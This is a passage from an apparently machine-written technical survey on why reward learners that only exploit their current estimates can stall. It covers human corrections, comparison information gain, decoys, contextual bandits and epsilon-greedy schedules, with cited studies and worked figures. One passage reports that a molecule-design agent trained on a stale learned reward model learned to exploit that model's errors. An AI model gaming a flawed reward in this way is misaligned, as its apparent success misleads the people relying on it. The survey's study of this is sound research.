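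The laptop's position causes the problem here, but a mistaken belief can also cause it. In another of their examples, the user pushes the robot away from a laptop that is near a table, and the robot learns to avoid both, though the user may want it to cross the table. The robot then plans its path around the table. If that path is far enough away, small corrections no longer affect the table feature, so they give the robot no evidence that could correct its mistake.

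### When useful feedback arrives anyway

A mean-belief policy can still produce informative feedback, because people sometimes intervene without being asked. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a two-armed robot carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet part of a table. The robot follows its current estimate of the reward, which brings it close enough to the mistake for a person to notice and push the arms away.

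The robot still has to interpret the push correctly. The person can guide only one arm at a time, so moving one away from an obstacle may bring the arms together and squeeze the bag. As Li and colleagues point out, a robot that treats each push as a separate event can wrongly infer that the person wants the bag squeezed. Their method considers the whole sequence of pushes instead.

People can also volunteer information about options the learner has not tried. In the two-option example, suppose the person interrupts to recommend B with probability 1/2 in each round if B is worth 1, and never interrupts otherwise. A mean-belief policy that switches to B when interrupted earns about 7.6 on average over ten rounds, almost as much as a policy that tries B at the start.

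In this version, silence is evidence too. One round without an interruption lowers the probability that B is worth 1 from 1/2 to 1/3, and three rounds lower it to 1/9. But this inference is valid only if the person knows about B. Someone who had never heard of B would stay silent whatever its value, and the learner would become confident that B was worthless without any evidence.

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) learn from both when and how people intervene, using 876 corrections from 120 people. One of their assumptions is that the person thinks the robot's behaviour is getting steadily worse until they step in. What happened before an intervention was especially useful for predicting later corrections, while the correction itself was especially useful for inferring the person's goal. They caution that a correction shows only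 how someone would change the robot's behaviour from one particular state, and that people's decisions to intervene do not always match whether the robot is succeeding.

Repeated feedback on the same action can also be hard to interpret. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) that whether trainers give positive or negative feedback on a decision depends partly on what the learner currently tends to do. For example, if trainers stop praising behaviour they have come to expect, a learner that repeats one action may get different feedback even though the action is as good as before.

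Varied tasks can prevent a stall even if the policy never explores. In simulations by Losey and O'Malley, the coffee robot faced 48 environments with different starting positions, laptop locations and table locations. Two versions of the robot received environments at random and always followed the best path under their current estimate. Each time, a simulated user corrected the point on the path with the largest error. Both learned, because the random environments varied where the path ran relative to the laptop and table. A third version chose environments that would reduce its uncertainty, and had a particular advantage when it began with a good estimate of one preference but a poor estimate of the other. A robot in a single, unchanging room would not benefit from this variety.

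### How much a comparison can reveal

Comparisons can also become uninformative. When the learner is only slightly uncertain about the difference in reward between two options, the information gain from asking a noisily rational person to compare them is approximately

Information gain ≈ ½ · p(1 − p) · Var(Δ).

Here Δ is the difference in reward, Var(Δ) is its variance under the belief, and p is the probability that the person prefers the first option, calculated at the mean difference. The reliability β is 1. The result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

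Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, proves a version of this formula for an answer that depends on a known quantity plus a small uncertain one. To see where the formula comes from, suppose Δ changes by a small amount d. The probability of the answer then changes by about p(1 − p)d, so its variance is about [p(1 − p)]² · Var(Δ). The answer has variance p(1 − p), and for small uncertainty the information gain is half the ratio of the first variance to the second.

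In the two-option example, A is either 0.6 better than B or 0.4 worse. The variance is 0.25 and p is about 0.52, so asking the person to compare A with B gives about 0.031 nats, or 0.045 bits. This is far less than the full bit from trying B, because the answer is noisy. But if the person picks B, the probability that B is worth 1, which is also B's mean value, rises from 0.50 to 0.63. That is above A's value of 0.6, so the mean-belief policy tries B next and the stall ends.

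The formula is less accurate when the uncertainty is large. For the coffee robot's choice between two routes in the background section, it gives 0.38 bits, while the exact figure is 0.30.

The information gain vanishes when the options are almost the same. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey et al., 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that assigns equal probability to every preferred merging speed from 20 to 30 mph. To try to halve this range, the car could ask whether its user would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 mph. A perfectly reliable answer would provide about one bit. But if the reward falls by 1 for each mile per hour away from the preferred speed, the two options' rewards differ by at most 0.2. The variance of that difference is about 0.04, and a noisily rational answer provides only 0.005 nats, or 0.007 bits.

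The gain also shrinks when the outcome is nearly certain. Suppose the variance is again 0.25, but one option is better by 4 on average. The person prefers it with probability 0.98, and the answer gives 0.0022 nats, a fourteenth of what the comparison between A and B gives. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compare this with chess, where a match between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about how good either player is. They analyze comparisons between language-model answers using Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data determine a parameter. By this measure too, a comparison is informative only if the answers really differ and the outcome is not too predictable.

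A mean-belief policy can easily fail either requirement. If it generates both options itself, they may be nearly identical, since it aims for the same best behaviour each time. If it instead compares its best option with one whose estimated reward is much lower, the answer is predictable.

An unpredictable answer may still contain no information. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close in value from those that are hard because the person can't easily see the difference. In his model, limited attention multiplies the reward difference by a factor β for each comparison, so the information falls with β². At β = 0, the answer is a coin toss even if one option is much better.

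Xing also derives a minimum number of answers needed to tell which of two options is better. If one option is better by 1 and the learner accepts a 5% chance of error, the learner needs at least 4 answers at β = 1 but at least 325 at β = 0.1. A learner that takes evenly split answers to mean the options are equally good could therefore miss a large difference that people had trouble seeing.

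## When the stall is permanent and when it is not

Suppose a doctor has two treatments, one that cures 70% of patients and one that cures 50%, but does not know these rates. The doctor tries each treatment once and from then on uses whichever has the higher observed cure rate. With probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, the better treatment fails on its first patient and the other succeeds. The doctor then never tries the better treatment again, because its observed rate stays at 0 while the other's falls towards 50% but always remains above 0. For every thousand patients treated after that, the doctor cures 200 fewer on average than the better treatment would have.

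Slivkins and colleagues call this kind of failure a classic example. The doctor here relies on observed averages, but a mean-belief policy is not much safer. If the doctor starts with a uniform belief about each cure rate, the same two results give a mean of 1/3 for the better treatment and 2/3 for the other. In about one case in seven, later failures lower the second mean below 1/3, and the doctor returns to the better treatment. In the other cases the doctor never returns to it, so the probability of a permanent stall is still at least 0.13.

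### From treatments to prices

The statistician Herbert Robbins identified this problem in 1952 and proposed that the learner depart from its estimates on a fixed schedule. People remained hopeful for longer about problems in which the options are related. In 1976, Anderson and Taylor simulated a learner that tries to bring a response, such as a patient's reaction to a drug, to a target level. It fits a straight line to past doses and responses, then picks the dose that would hit the target if the line were right. The simulations suggested that the estimates would converge to the true values. In 1982, Lai and Robbins found a counterexample in which the dose can converge to the edge of the permitted range instead of the correct value.

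In *Simultaneously Learning and Optimizing Using Controlled Variance Pricing*, den Boer and Zwart (2014) extended the argument to a seller who estimates a linear demand curve and always charges the price that would be best if the estimate were correct. They proved that, with positive probability, the seller charges the maximum permitted price in every period from the third onwards, although the best price is lower. They note that this probability may be very small, and that a real manager whose price was stuck at the maximum would raise the maximum. But their simulations suggest that the price can also converge to a value below the maximum, and that its limit differs from the best price with probability one.

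That seller uses a point estimate, but the mean-belief seller in the background section, who is unsure which of two demand curves is correct, can get stuck too. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi proved that if the two curves predict the same sales at exactly one price, the seller's prices converge either to that uninformative price or to the best price, each with positive probability. *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model* (Keskin and Zeevi, 2014) summarises this result.

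For example, suppose average sales at price p are either 14 − 2p or 8 − 0.5p. At a price of 4, both curves predict sales of 6. If the seller gives the flatter curve a probability of 1/3, the average curve is 12 − 1.5p, and the best price for that curve is 4. Sales at this price cannot change the belief, so the seller charges 4 forever. If the flatter curve is the true one, the best price is 8, and the seller earns 24 per period instead of 32.

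The economist Michael Rothschild showed in 1974 that even an optimal learner can fail in this way if it discounts future rewards, and he called such failures "incomplete learning."

### An estimate that nothing corrects

In their work on certainty-equivalence control, Keskin and Zeevi show that the learner can get stuck even without a ceiling or any other limit on its actions. In their basic model, the learner chooses a number x, called the control, and observes

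y = θ·x + noise,

where θ is unknown. The control could be how far a doctor departs from a standard dose whose effect is already known, with θ as the patient's responsiveness. After each response, the learner computes the least-squares estimate

θ̂ = Σ x·y / Σ x²,

where the sums run over all past periods. It then sets the next control to the value that would be best if θ̂ were correct.

In their main example, the true θ is 2.5 and the learner sets the control to x = θ̂ − 1. If the estimate is ever exactly 1, the control is 0 and the response is pure noise. A control of 0 adds nothing to either sum in the formula, so every later estimate is also 1.

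The estimate has zero probability of equaling exactly 1, but it can converge to 1. Each period adds x², the square of the control, to the learner's information about θ. With the correct estimate, the control is 1.5 and each period adds 2.25. With an estimate of 1.1, the control is 0.1 and each period adds 0.01, so learning is 225 times slower. An estimate close to 1 therefore tends to stay close to 1, and Keskin and Zeevi prove that it converges there with positive probability. Otherwise it converges to the true value.

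In 2,000 simulated runs with a noise standard deviation of 3, about 20% of the estimates converged to 1. Extending the runs from 10,000 to 30,000 periods left them stuck there. But if the learner knows in advance that θ lies in a range for which the control is never 0, the same policy learns the true value with probability one.

### What frees the learner

The stall is not permanent if the learner adds a small random nudge of fixed average size to every control, because the sum of x² then grows in proportion to time and the estimate cannot remain wrong. The nudges reduce the reward somewhat, and methods such as den Boer and Zwart's controlled variance pricing are designed to keep this loss small.

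Keskin and Zeevi prove that bounded fluctuations in θ do not have the same effect. At a control of 0, the response is pure noise whatever θ is. In one simulation, θ repeatedly rose slowly from 2.5 to 4.5 and fell back, and 20% of the estimates still converged to 1. When θ followed a random walk, which kept bringing it back towards 1, the estimates converged to 1 in about 45% of runs. By analogy, changes in people's tastes are not guaranteed to end a reward learner's stall.

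Drift in one direction can help if it is fast enough. When θ moved steadily away from 1, reaching about 9.6 by period 10,000, more than 96% of the estimates followed it. As θ grows, the effect of even a small control becomes easier to distinguish from the noise.

Forgetting old data also helps. In Keskin and Zeevi's limited-memory policy, the learner holds each control fixed until it has gathered a set amount of information, which increases slowly over time. It then computes a new estimate from that stretch alone. The learner still chooses the control that looks best, so it never explores deliberately. Keskin and Zeevi prove that in a static environment the estimates converge to the true value, and in their simulations more than 95% of runs eventually had an error below 5%.

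This method can be very slow, though. With the settings in those simulations, a control of 1.5 takes roughly a thousand periods to yield enough information for a new estimate, and a control of 0.1 would take about 300,000. The learner eventually leaves the neighbourhood of the trap, but it may lose a lot of reward first.

### Decoys

Slivkins and colleagues give a general account of when exploitation is enough. The learner has K options and a known, finite list of candidate reward functions, one of which is true. In each round, it uses least squares to find the candidate that best fits the noisy payoffs it has observed, then chooses the best option under that candidate.

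A decoy is a false candidate that ranks the wrong option first but correctly predicts that option's reward. In the previous section's two-option example, A is worth 0.6, and B is worth either 1 or 0. If B is really worth 1, the candidate that gives B a value of 0 is a decoy, because it ranks A first and correctly predicts A's reward of 0.6. If B is really worth 0, there is no decoy, because the false candidate ranks B first and a few tries of B refute it.

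Slivkins and colleagues call a problem self-identifiable if knowing the exact value of any suboptimal option is enough to show that it is suboptimal. Suppose a learner knows that the values of two options add up to 1. Once it knows that one has a value of 0.3, it can work out that the other has a value of 0.7, so the first is suboptimal.

A problem is self-identifiable exactly when it has no decoy. If knowing a suboptimal option's value does not show that it is suboptimal, then some candidate assigns the option its true value but ranks it first, and this candidate is a decoy. Conversely, if there is a decoy, knowing the value of the option it ranks first does not rule out that this option is the best.

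Their main theorem has two halves. The first uses a gap Γ, which is the smallest non-zero difference between an option's true value and its value under another candidate. If the problem is self-identifiable, then for any initial data from T₀ rounds,

expected regret after t rounds ≤ T₀ + (K/Γ)² · O(log t),

where O(log t) means at most a constant times log t. The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero.

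To see why, suppose the learner has chosen a suboptimal option many times. The option's average payoff is then very probably within Γ/2 of its true value. Any candidate that gives the option a different value fits the data worse than the true function does, so the learner selects a candidate that gives the option its true value. Since the problem is self-identifiable, the option is suboptimal under that candidate too, and the learner chooses something else.

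The second half assumes that there is a decoy and that the learner starts with one sample of each option. With some positive probability p, it then chooses the decoy's option in every later round. Its expected regret is at least

(t − T₀) · p · (loss per round),

which grows in proportion to time.

The proof combines two independent events. In the first, the initial samples of all the other options are close to what the decoy predicts. In the second, the average payoff of the decoy's option stays close to its true value in every later round. Both events have positive probability, and when both occur the decoy fits the data best in every round. Slivkins and colleagues prove a similar but less complete result for infinitely many candidates.

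### How likely is a permanent stall?

The guaranteed lower bound on p is exp(−O(K/Γ²)), where Γ is now the gap between the decoy and the other candidates. With ten options and a gap of 0.1, K/Γ² is 1,000. If the unspecified constant were 1, the bound would be about 10⁻⁴³⁴. Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge that the failure probability may be very small, and name better bounds as a goal for future work.

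However, the bound allows for the worst case, and the actual probability can be much higher. Suppose B is worth 1 in the two-option example, and every payoff has noise with a standard deviation of 1. After one sample of each option, the learner concludes that B is worth 0 if its sample of B is below 0.5, which happens 31% of the time. It then always picks A, whose payoffs fit both candidates equally well, so it never corrects the mistake. With 25 initial samples of B, the failure probability falls to 0.6%, and with 100 it falls to about 3 in 10 million.

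The size of the loss per round matters too, because regret grows linearly whether that constant loss is large or trivial. Suppose the true reward for setting a dial to position a is 0.8 − (a − 0.5)², and a false candidate predicts 0.79 − (a − 0.4)². The false candidate is a decoy because its maximum is at 0.4, where both functions equal 0.79. A learner that follows it forever loses only 0.01 per round.

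### Which problems have decoys

Slivkins and colleagues apply their theorem to several standard ways options can be related. They represent each by a finite grid of values, as the theorem requires.

| How the options are related | Result for a learner that only exploits |
|---|---|
| Reward is a weighted sum of features, in one fixed situation (linear) | Almost every true function has a decoy |
| Similar options have similar rewards (Lipschitz) | Almost every true function has a decoy |
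| Reward is a polynomial in one number | Almost every true function has a decoy |
| Weighted sum of features, in sufficiently varied situations | No decoys |
| Weighted sum of features, in situations that vary too little | Decoys can exist |
| Similar options in similar situations have similar rewards | Almost every true function has a decoy |

In the linear case, a decoy can have the right direction for every feature except the least important one. Suppose a robot can stay far from a laptop (+1) or close to it (−1), and likewise for a human. The true weights are 0.6 for the laptop and 0.2 for the human, so staying far from both gives a reward of 0.8. Under a decoy with weights 0.2 and −0.2, the best behaviour is to stay far from the laptop but close to the human, with a predicted reward of 0.4. The true reward for this behaviour is also 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so observing it gives no evidence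 against the decoy.

Decoys are even easier to construct if the learner assumes only that similar options have similar rewards. For almost any suboptimal option, a decoy can be a function that matches the true reward at that option and decreases in every direction from it. Choosing that option repeatedly reveals little about distant ones. Slivkins and colleagues suggest that exploitation succeeds only when situations vary and the reward has a form that lets the learner draw precise conclusions about untried options.

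### A mean-belief policy can stall without a decoy

The learner in this theorem always acts on a single candidate. A strict mean-belief policy instead averages the candidates, which can make it safer or less safe.

A mean-belief policy can be safer because a decoy does not always trap it. In the two-option example, a learner that is optimistic enough about B tries B at once, even though the other candidate is a decoy.

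But it can also get stuck when there is no decoy. The robot that makes office supplies hedges with a mixed batch when the person is equally likely to value only staples or only paperclips. Suppose it now observes the reward from each batch. A mixed batch gives a reward of 50 in either case, so the robot learns nothing and keeps making mixed batches forever. One specialised batch would have shown which item the person values, and the robot could then have got 90 per batch.

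This problem is self-identifiable, because a mixed batch is not the best option under either candidate. A learner that committed to one candidate would make a specialised batch and get a reward of either 90 or 0, which would reveal which candidate was true. Slivkins and colleagues show that, in self-identifiable problems, any learner succeeds if it avoids options it has already identified as suboptimal. The mean-belief policy does not meet this condition, because it keeps choosing the mixed batch as a hedge. A strict mean-belief policy can therefore fail to learn even when there are no decoys.

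### When situations vary enough

Exploitation alone can be enough when the learner faces varied situations, because the option that looks best in one may look worse in another. In a contextual bandit, the learner sees features before each choice, such as a patient's medical record or the details of several loan applications.

Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit*, study how much variation is needed. In each round of their model, an adversary who has seen all previous rounds picks the features of every option. Random noise with standard deviation σ then shifts each feature slightly. An option's expected reward is a weighted sum of its features.

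If all options share the same weights, the learner needs no initial data. With high probability, its regret over T rounds with d features is at most about √(Td)/σ², ignoring logarithmic factors. With 100 times as many rounds, this bound grows only tenfold, so the average regret per round shrinks. Halving the noise σ makes the bound four times as large. The learner succeeds because the features of the options it chooses vary in every direction, even though it chooses only those that look best, so each choice provides evidence about every weight.

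The result changes if each option has its own weights, as when several drugs each work best for different patients. Data on one drug then provide no evidence about another, so a drug that looks bad for everyone gets no further trials. Kannan and colleagues prove that the learner needs some initial samples of each option. The number required does not depend on T, but it increases as the noise gets smaller. Without enough initial samples, regret on some simple problems has a constant probability of growing in proportion to time.

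Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, study two options that each have their own weights, with situations drawn at random from a fixed distribution. They call their condition covariate diversity. For a feature vector X, it requires a constant λ₀ > 0 such that, for every direction u,

smallest eigenvalue of E[X·Xᵀ · 1(Xᵀu ≥ 0)] ≥ λ₀,

where the indicator 1(·) is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In other words, if a flat boundary through the origin divides the possible situations in two, the features must still vary in every direction on each side.

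With two options, the learner's estimates always create such a boundary, with a different option looking better on each side. Under covariate diversity, both options therefore keep receiving varied samples, however wrong the estimates are. Bastani and colleagues prove that regret then grows at the slowest possible rate under exploitation alone.

The condition fails if one of the features is constant, because the estimates could then make one treatment look better for every patient. With three or more treatments, one may look worse than some alternative for every patient. In such cases, Bastani and colleagues prove only that exploitation succeeds with some probability. Their Greedy-First algorithm exploits until a statistical test shows that its estimates are not improving fast enough, and then starts to explore.

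Bastani and colleagues cite tests on real data by Bietti and others, in which a greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of other bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. The result suggests that natural variation often provides enough exploration, but a designer can't use it to determine whether a new problem is one of the exceptions.

### When every option depends on the same unknown

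Varied situations are unnecessary if every option provides evidence about the same unknown number. In Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis (2009), in *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy*, the payoff of option i is

aᵢ + bᵢ·Z + noise,

where the learner knows aᵢ and bᵢ but not Z. For example, a seller may know how many people would take a product for free but not how quickly demand falls as the price rises. Sales at any price above zero are then evidence about the same slope.

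If no bᵢ is zero, the learner's mean for Z converges to the true value under any policy. Both a policy that only exploits and the optimal policy for discounted rewards eventually settle on the best option. Mersereau and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a simple variant of the exploitation policy has finite total regret for any fixed Z, although the regret can be large if two options are almost equally good.

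A single option with bᵢ = 0 can bring the stall back. Its payoff contains no evidence about Z, so once a mean-belief policy picks it, the belief stops changing and the policy never picks anything else. Mersereau and colleagues call such an option a retirement option, and prove that a learner may retire even though another option is better. Option A in the two-option example is a retirement option, and a control of 0 has the same effect in Keskin and Zeevi's model.

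### Which conditions can human feedback meet?

Slivkins and colleagues extend their theorem to settings where the learner observes other feedback along with its reward. Each candidate predicts the probabilities of all the rewards and observations a policy might produce, and the learner selects the candidate under which its data are most probable. A decoy must now match the true probabilities of everything the learner observes while following the decoy's own best policy. The same two conclusions hold, with different bounds, if the probabilities that the candidates assign to any outcome never differ too much.

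This covers some forms of reward learning, such as a person giving every outcome a numerical score that equals its reward on average. It does not cover a learner that sees only comparisons or corrections, because Slivkins and colleagues exclude feedback without an observed reward. The basic obstacle remains for such a learner, and a false reward function has to match the true one in fewer respects. If both predict the same human responses to everything the false one's best policy does, those responses cannot refute the false one, even if the policy's actual reward is much lower than predicted. The coffee robot in the previous section, which wrongly avoids a table, can be stuck this way.

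Extra feedback can also remove a decoy. If the person sometimes interrupts to recommend a good B, as in the previous section, the false candidate predicts different observations from the true one even while the learner keeps choosing A.

A reward learner may come close to the context conditions if it applies one set of weights to many different tasks. A household robot that works in many rooms will see different combinations of distances and obstacles, and the requests that people send to a language model vary even more. But the theorems require variation in every feature that affects the reward, among the options the learner actually chooses. They also assume that the reward really is a weighted sum of the listed features, or at least that the true function is among the candidates. A flexible reward model that assumes only that similar answers have similar values is closer to the Lipschitz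 case, in which decoys are common. (Language-model training often also keeps the policy close to a reference model, so that it continues to try a range of answers.)

The condition about a single shared unknown is harder to meet because people usually care about several things at once. It could hold for a narrow task, such as learning how much someone values speed relative to comfort, as long as the person's response to every option the learner might choose depends on this trade-off.

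Initial samples are the easiest thing for designers to provide. In the noisy two-option example, 25 initial samples of B reduced the risk of a permanent stall from 31% to 0.6%. But samples collected before deployment help only with options and features present at the time, so they would not help a robot that first encounters lava after training.

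## Epsilon-greedy exploration: acting at random now and then

Instead of relying only on initial samples, a learner can keep sampling while it works. The simplest way to do this is epsilon-greedy exploration. In each round, the learner picks an option at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise picks the one that looks best under its current estimate. With K options, the probabilities are

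P(option that looks best) = 1 − ε + ε/K,
P(any other option) = ε/K.

The random pick can be the option that already looks best, so with two options and ε = 0.1, the learner chooses the other option in only 5% of rounds.

Epsilon-greedy exploration requires only a point estimate, so a designer can add it to a mean-belief policy in a line of code. It ignores uncertainty, so the random draw is as likely to pick an option the learner has sampled a thousand times as one it has never tried.

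### What the learner randomises

A reward learner can randomise a single action, a whole behaviour or a question, and people respond differently to each.

Suppose the coffee robot makes one random movement and then returns to its plan. A person may correct the movement if they notice it, but a random 10 cm shift teaches the robot no more about a laptop a metre away than a 10 cm push does. What the robot learns also depends on whether anyone is watching. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a human supervisor who gives an agent its rewards and then leaves. The task stays the same, but the agent no longer sees the rewards, so a random action can reduce its reward without teaching it anything about that reward.

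The robot could instead choose a complete route at random and follow it to the end. The person then sees a coherent alternative, such as a path straight over the laptop, and can judge it as a whole. But a bad route does more harm than a bad movement, because the robot does not return to its plan halfway.

In the version that randomises only questions, the robot always follows its best route but sometimes asks the person about randomly chosen routes. The answers can concern behaviour that the robot would never have shown. Asking takes the person's attention but does not reduce the reward.

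### Epsilon in the two-option example

Option A is worth 0.6, while B is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, and a single try reveals which. With ε = 0.1, the learner tries B with probability 0.05 each round. The probability that B is still untried is 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60, after 10 rounds and 0.006 after 100 rounds.

Until it tries B, the learner earns 0.595 a round on average. Afterwards it earns 0.98 a round if B is worth 1 and 0.57 if B is worth 0, for an average of 0.775. The expected total over T rounds is 0.775T − 3.6(1 − 0.95ᵀ). The table compares this total with the totals for other values of ε.

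| Policy | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-belief policy (ε = 0) | 6.0 | 60.0 | 600.0 |
| ε = 0.02 | 6.1 | 67.1 | 775.4 |
| ε = 0.1 | 6.3 | 73.9 | 771.4 |
| ε = 0.5 | 6.4 | 67.1 | 674.6 |
| B once, then the better option | 7.7 | 79.7 | 799.7 |

Every value of ε beats the mean-belief policy, but the best of the three is different in each column. *ε-BMC* (2020) notes that the right value usually depends on the problem and that people find it by trial and error. It proposes a method that adjusts ε automatically during learning.

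If the learner randomises only its questions, it can ask a noisily rational person to compare A with B. As in the earlier example, a first answer of "B" makes the mean-belief policy try B. If the first answer is "A", the probability that B is worth 1 falls to 0.38, and it then takes two "B" answers in a row to raise it above 0.6.

### How fast epsilon should fall

A learner with a constant ε keeps choosing at random long after it has learned all it needs. In the example, it loses 0.025 a round forever, so its regret grows linearly. Keskin and Zeevi make the same point about a seller who charges a test price in a fixed fraction of periods.

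The obvious remedy is to reduce ε over time. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a schedule for payoffs between 0 and 1:

εₙ = min(1, cK / (d²n)).

Here n is the round number, c is a constant the designer chooses, and d is a positive number no larger than the gap between the best and second-best average payoffs. They proved that, for large enough c, the probability of choosing any particular worse option in round n is at most about c/(d²n). The sum of 1/n over the rounds grows logarithmically, so the regret grows at most logarithmically.

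The schedule works because it supplies just enough samples. By round n, the learner has tried each option at random roughly (c/d²) · log n times. The probability that an average of m payoffs is wrong by at least half the gap falls about as fast as exp(−m·d²/2), which is n to the power −c/2 when m = (c/d²) · log n. If c is large enough, mistaken rankings become rare faster than random choices do, and nearly all the remaining loss comes from exploration.

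Suppose there are two options whose mean rewards differ by 0.1, and c = 5. The learner chooses entirely at random for the first 1,000 rounds, and ε then falls to 0.1 by round 10,000 and 0.01 by round 100,000. The learner loses about 115 in expected reward to random choices between rounds 1,000 and 10,000, and about 115 more between rounds 10,000 and 100,000. With a constant ε of 0.1, the losses over the same two periods would be 45 and 450, and the next tenfold increase in rounds would add 4,500.

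If ε falls too fast, the stall can return. In the two-option example, suppose ε starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 10% every round. The probability that the learner never tries B is 0.60. With εₙ = 1/n, the probability that B is untried falls to 0.06 after 100 rounds and keeps falling toward zero.

The schedule depends on the gap, which the learner does not know. If the designer sets d too high, exploration declines too soon and the guarantee no longer applies. If d is a tenth of the true gap, the initial random phase is a hundred times longer than it needs to be.

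Auer and colleagues tested the schedule on seven bandit problems with two or ten options, over 100,000 rounds. With d set to the true gap and c tuned for each problem, it almost always performed best. But no single value of c worked reasonably well on all seven problems, and on most, performance dropped quickly when c was badly tuned. The schedule also did worse on two of the ten-option problems, because it spreads its random choices evenly over all the poor options. A method that adds a bonus to options with few samples performed about as well in most cases without tuning.

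### Several deviations in a row

One random choice is enough to try any option in a bandit, but in a longer task a learner may have to deviate from its usual behaviour several times in a row to reach a state that gives informative feedback.

Suppose there are two actions at each step and ε = 0.1. The learner makes n particular deviations in a row with probability 0.05ⁿ, which is 1 in 20 for one deviation, 1 in 8,000 for three, and about 1 in 10 trillion for ten. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) calls this kind of random perturbation "dithering" and argues that reliably efficient learning needs exploration coordinated over many steps.

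Acting at random for a whole attempt, rather than at individual steps, helps in some tasks of this kind. A learner that does this in one attempt out of ten makes the ten right choices with probability 0.1 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. But if reaching the informative state takes twenty ordinary steps and then one deviation, a learner that randomises individual steps reaches it in about 1 attempt in 56, compared with about 1 in 21 million for one that randomises whole attempts.

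*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the reward function matters, using a grid where an agent has exactly 13 steps to reach a goal. If only the goal gives a reward, an epsilon-greedy agent needs a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the length of the route. Small rewards along the way make the task much easier, because the agent can find them one at a time. With four actions and ε = 0.1, the probability of making two particular deviations from the greedy policy is 1 in 1,600, while the probability of making thirteen is about 1 in 7 × 10²⁰.

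In another version of the grid, the breadcrumbs lead to the wrong corner. The agent learns to follow them, gets stuck, and again needs exponentially many attempts to find the goal. A reward learner can produce such a misleading trail itself if its mistaken estimate assigns a reward to each step in the wrong direction.

### When random actions are enough

Dann and colleagues generalise these cases. For an agent with a suboptimal policy, they consider a better policy and calculate

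α = (value of better policy − value of current policy) / √c,

where c measures how much more often either policy visits some situation than the exploring agent does. They use whichever better policy gives the largest α. The agent acts on suboptimal policies for at most about H²d/α² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps in an episode and d measures the complexity of the problem.

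If actions do not affect which situation comes next, c is at most K/ε, where K is the number of actions. With two actions and ε = 0.1, this limit is 20. In the worst case, c can be as large as (K/ε)^H. With a well-chosen ε, the bound on average regret after T episodes shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(h+2)), where h is roughly the number of specific deviations the agent must make in a row. Halving the bound takes 8 times as many episodes if h is 1, but 32,768 times as many if h is 13.

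Many standard benchmarks are far from the worst case. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) analysed 155 environments without random transitions, most of them based on video games. For each action, they calculated the average return if all later actions were random. In 104 of the environments, always taking the action with the highest average return was optimal, so an agent could learn to act optimally by observing the results of random actions.

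PPO, a popular algorithm that explores at random but doesn't use the epsilon-greedy rule, found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the analysis to environments with random transitions, using an algorithm that alternates between exploring purely at random and fitting a model to the data.

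In all this work the agent sees its reward. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) considers agents that may have to accept a penalty to see it. In one example, an agent is in a corridor with a small-reward coin nearby and a large-reward coin at the far end. It receives the reward for any coin it collects, but sees the amount only if it has first pressed a button that turns on monitoring, which carries a penalty. A mean-belief policy has no reason to press the button. An epsilon-greedy agent presses it by chance sooner or later, but may then greedily switch monitoring off before reaching a coin.

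Parisi and colleagues use counts instead of chance to decide when the agent explores. Their agent finds the state-action pair it has tried least often. If log t divided by that pair's count is above a threshold, where t is the number of steps so far, the agent goes to that state and takes that action. Otherwise it exploits. It keeps the same target until it arrives, so it does not depend on a lucky run of random actions, and it explores less as the counts grow. They prove that it converges to an optimal policy, provided every reward can be observed in some way, and report that it outperformed existing methods in small test environments. For rewards that may never be observable, *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* proposes an agent that explores first and then assumes the worst about any action whose outcome is still unknown.

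### Varying epsilon with a learned reward

In *Actively Learning Costly Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Eberhard, Metni and colleagues (2022) tested different values of ε as part of a study of learned rewards. Their agent designs molecules by making at most 40 small changes. Because true scores take a lot of computation in realistic applications, a neural network predicts them and the agent learns from the predictions. From time to time, the system computes the true scores of selected molecules and retrains the network. In this experiment it used about 4,000 true scores and 200,000 predictions.

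The probability of a random action started at 100% and fell exponentially to about 1% by episode 5,000. Eberhard and colleagues also tried higher final values and partly linear schedules, but neither improved the results. This is weak evidence about stalls because they tested the final values on an agent trained on the true scores, which doesn't show whether more randomness would help an agent with a mistaken reward model.

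In another, more relevant comparison, an agent whose network never received new true scores stopped improving, and on a measure of drug-likeness it learned to exploit the network's errors. An agent whose network received regular updates performed about as well as one trained on the true scores. Random actions took the first agent to unfamiliar molecules too, but its only feedback there was a prediction from the same faulty network. In a separate task that allowed only five changes per molecule, updating the network made no measurable difference, probably because the agent could not get far from the molecules in the original data.

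*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar test on language models, with an exploration bonus instead of random actions. A moderate bonus worked best, and a very large one slightly reduced the final reward.

### Danger and wasted attention

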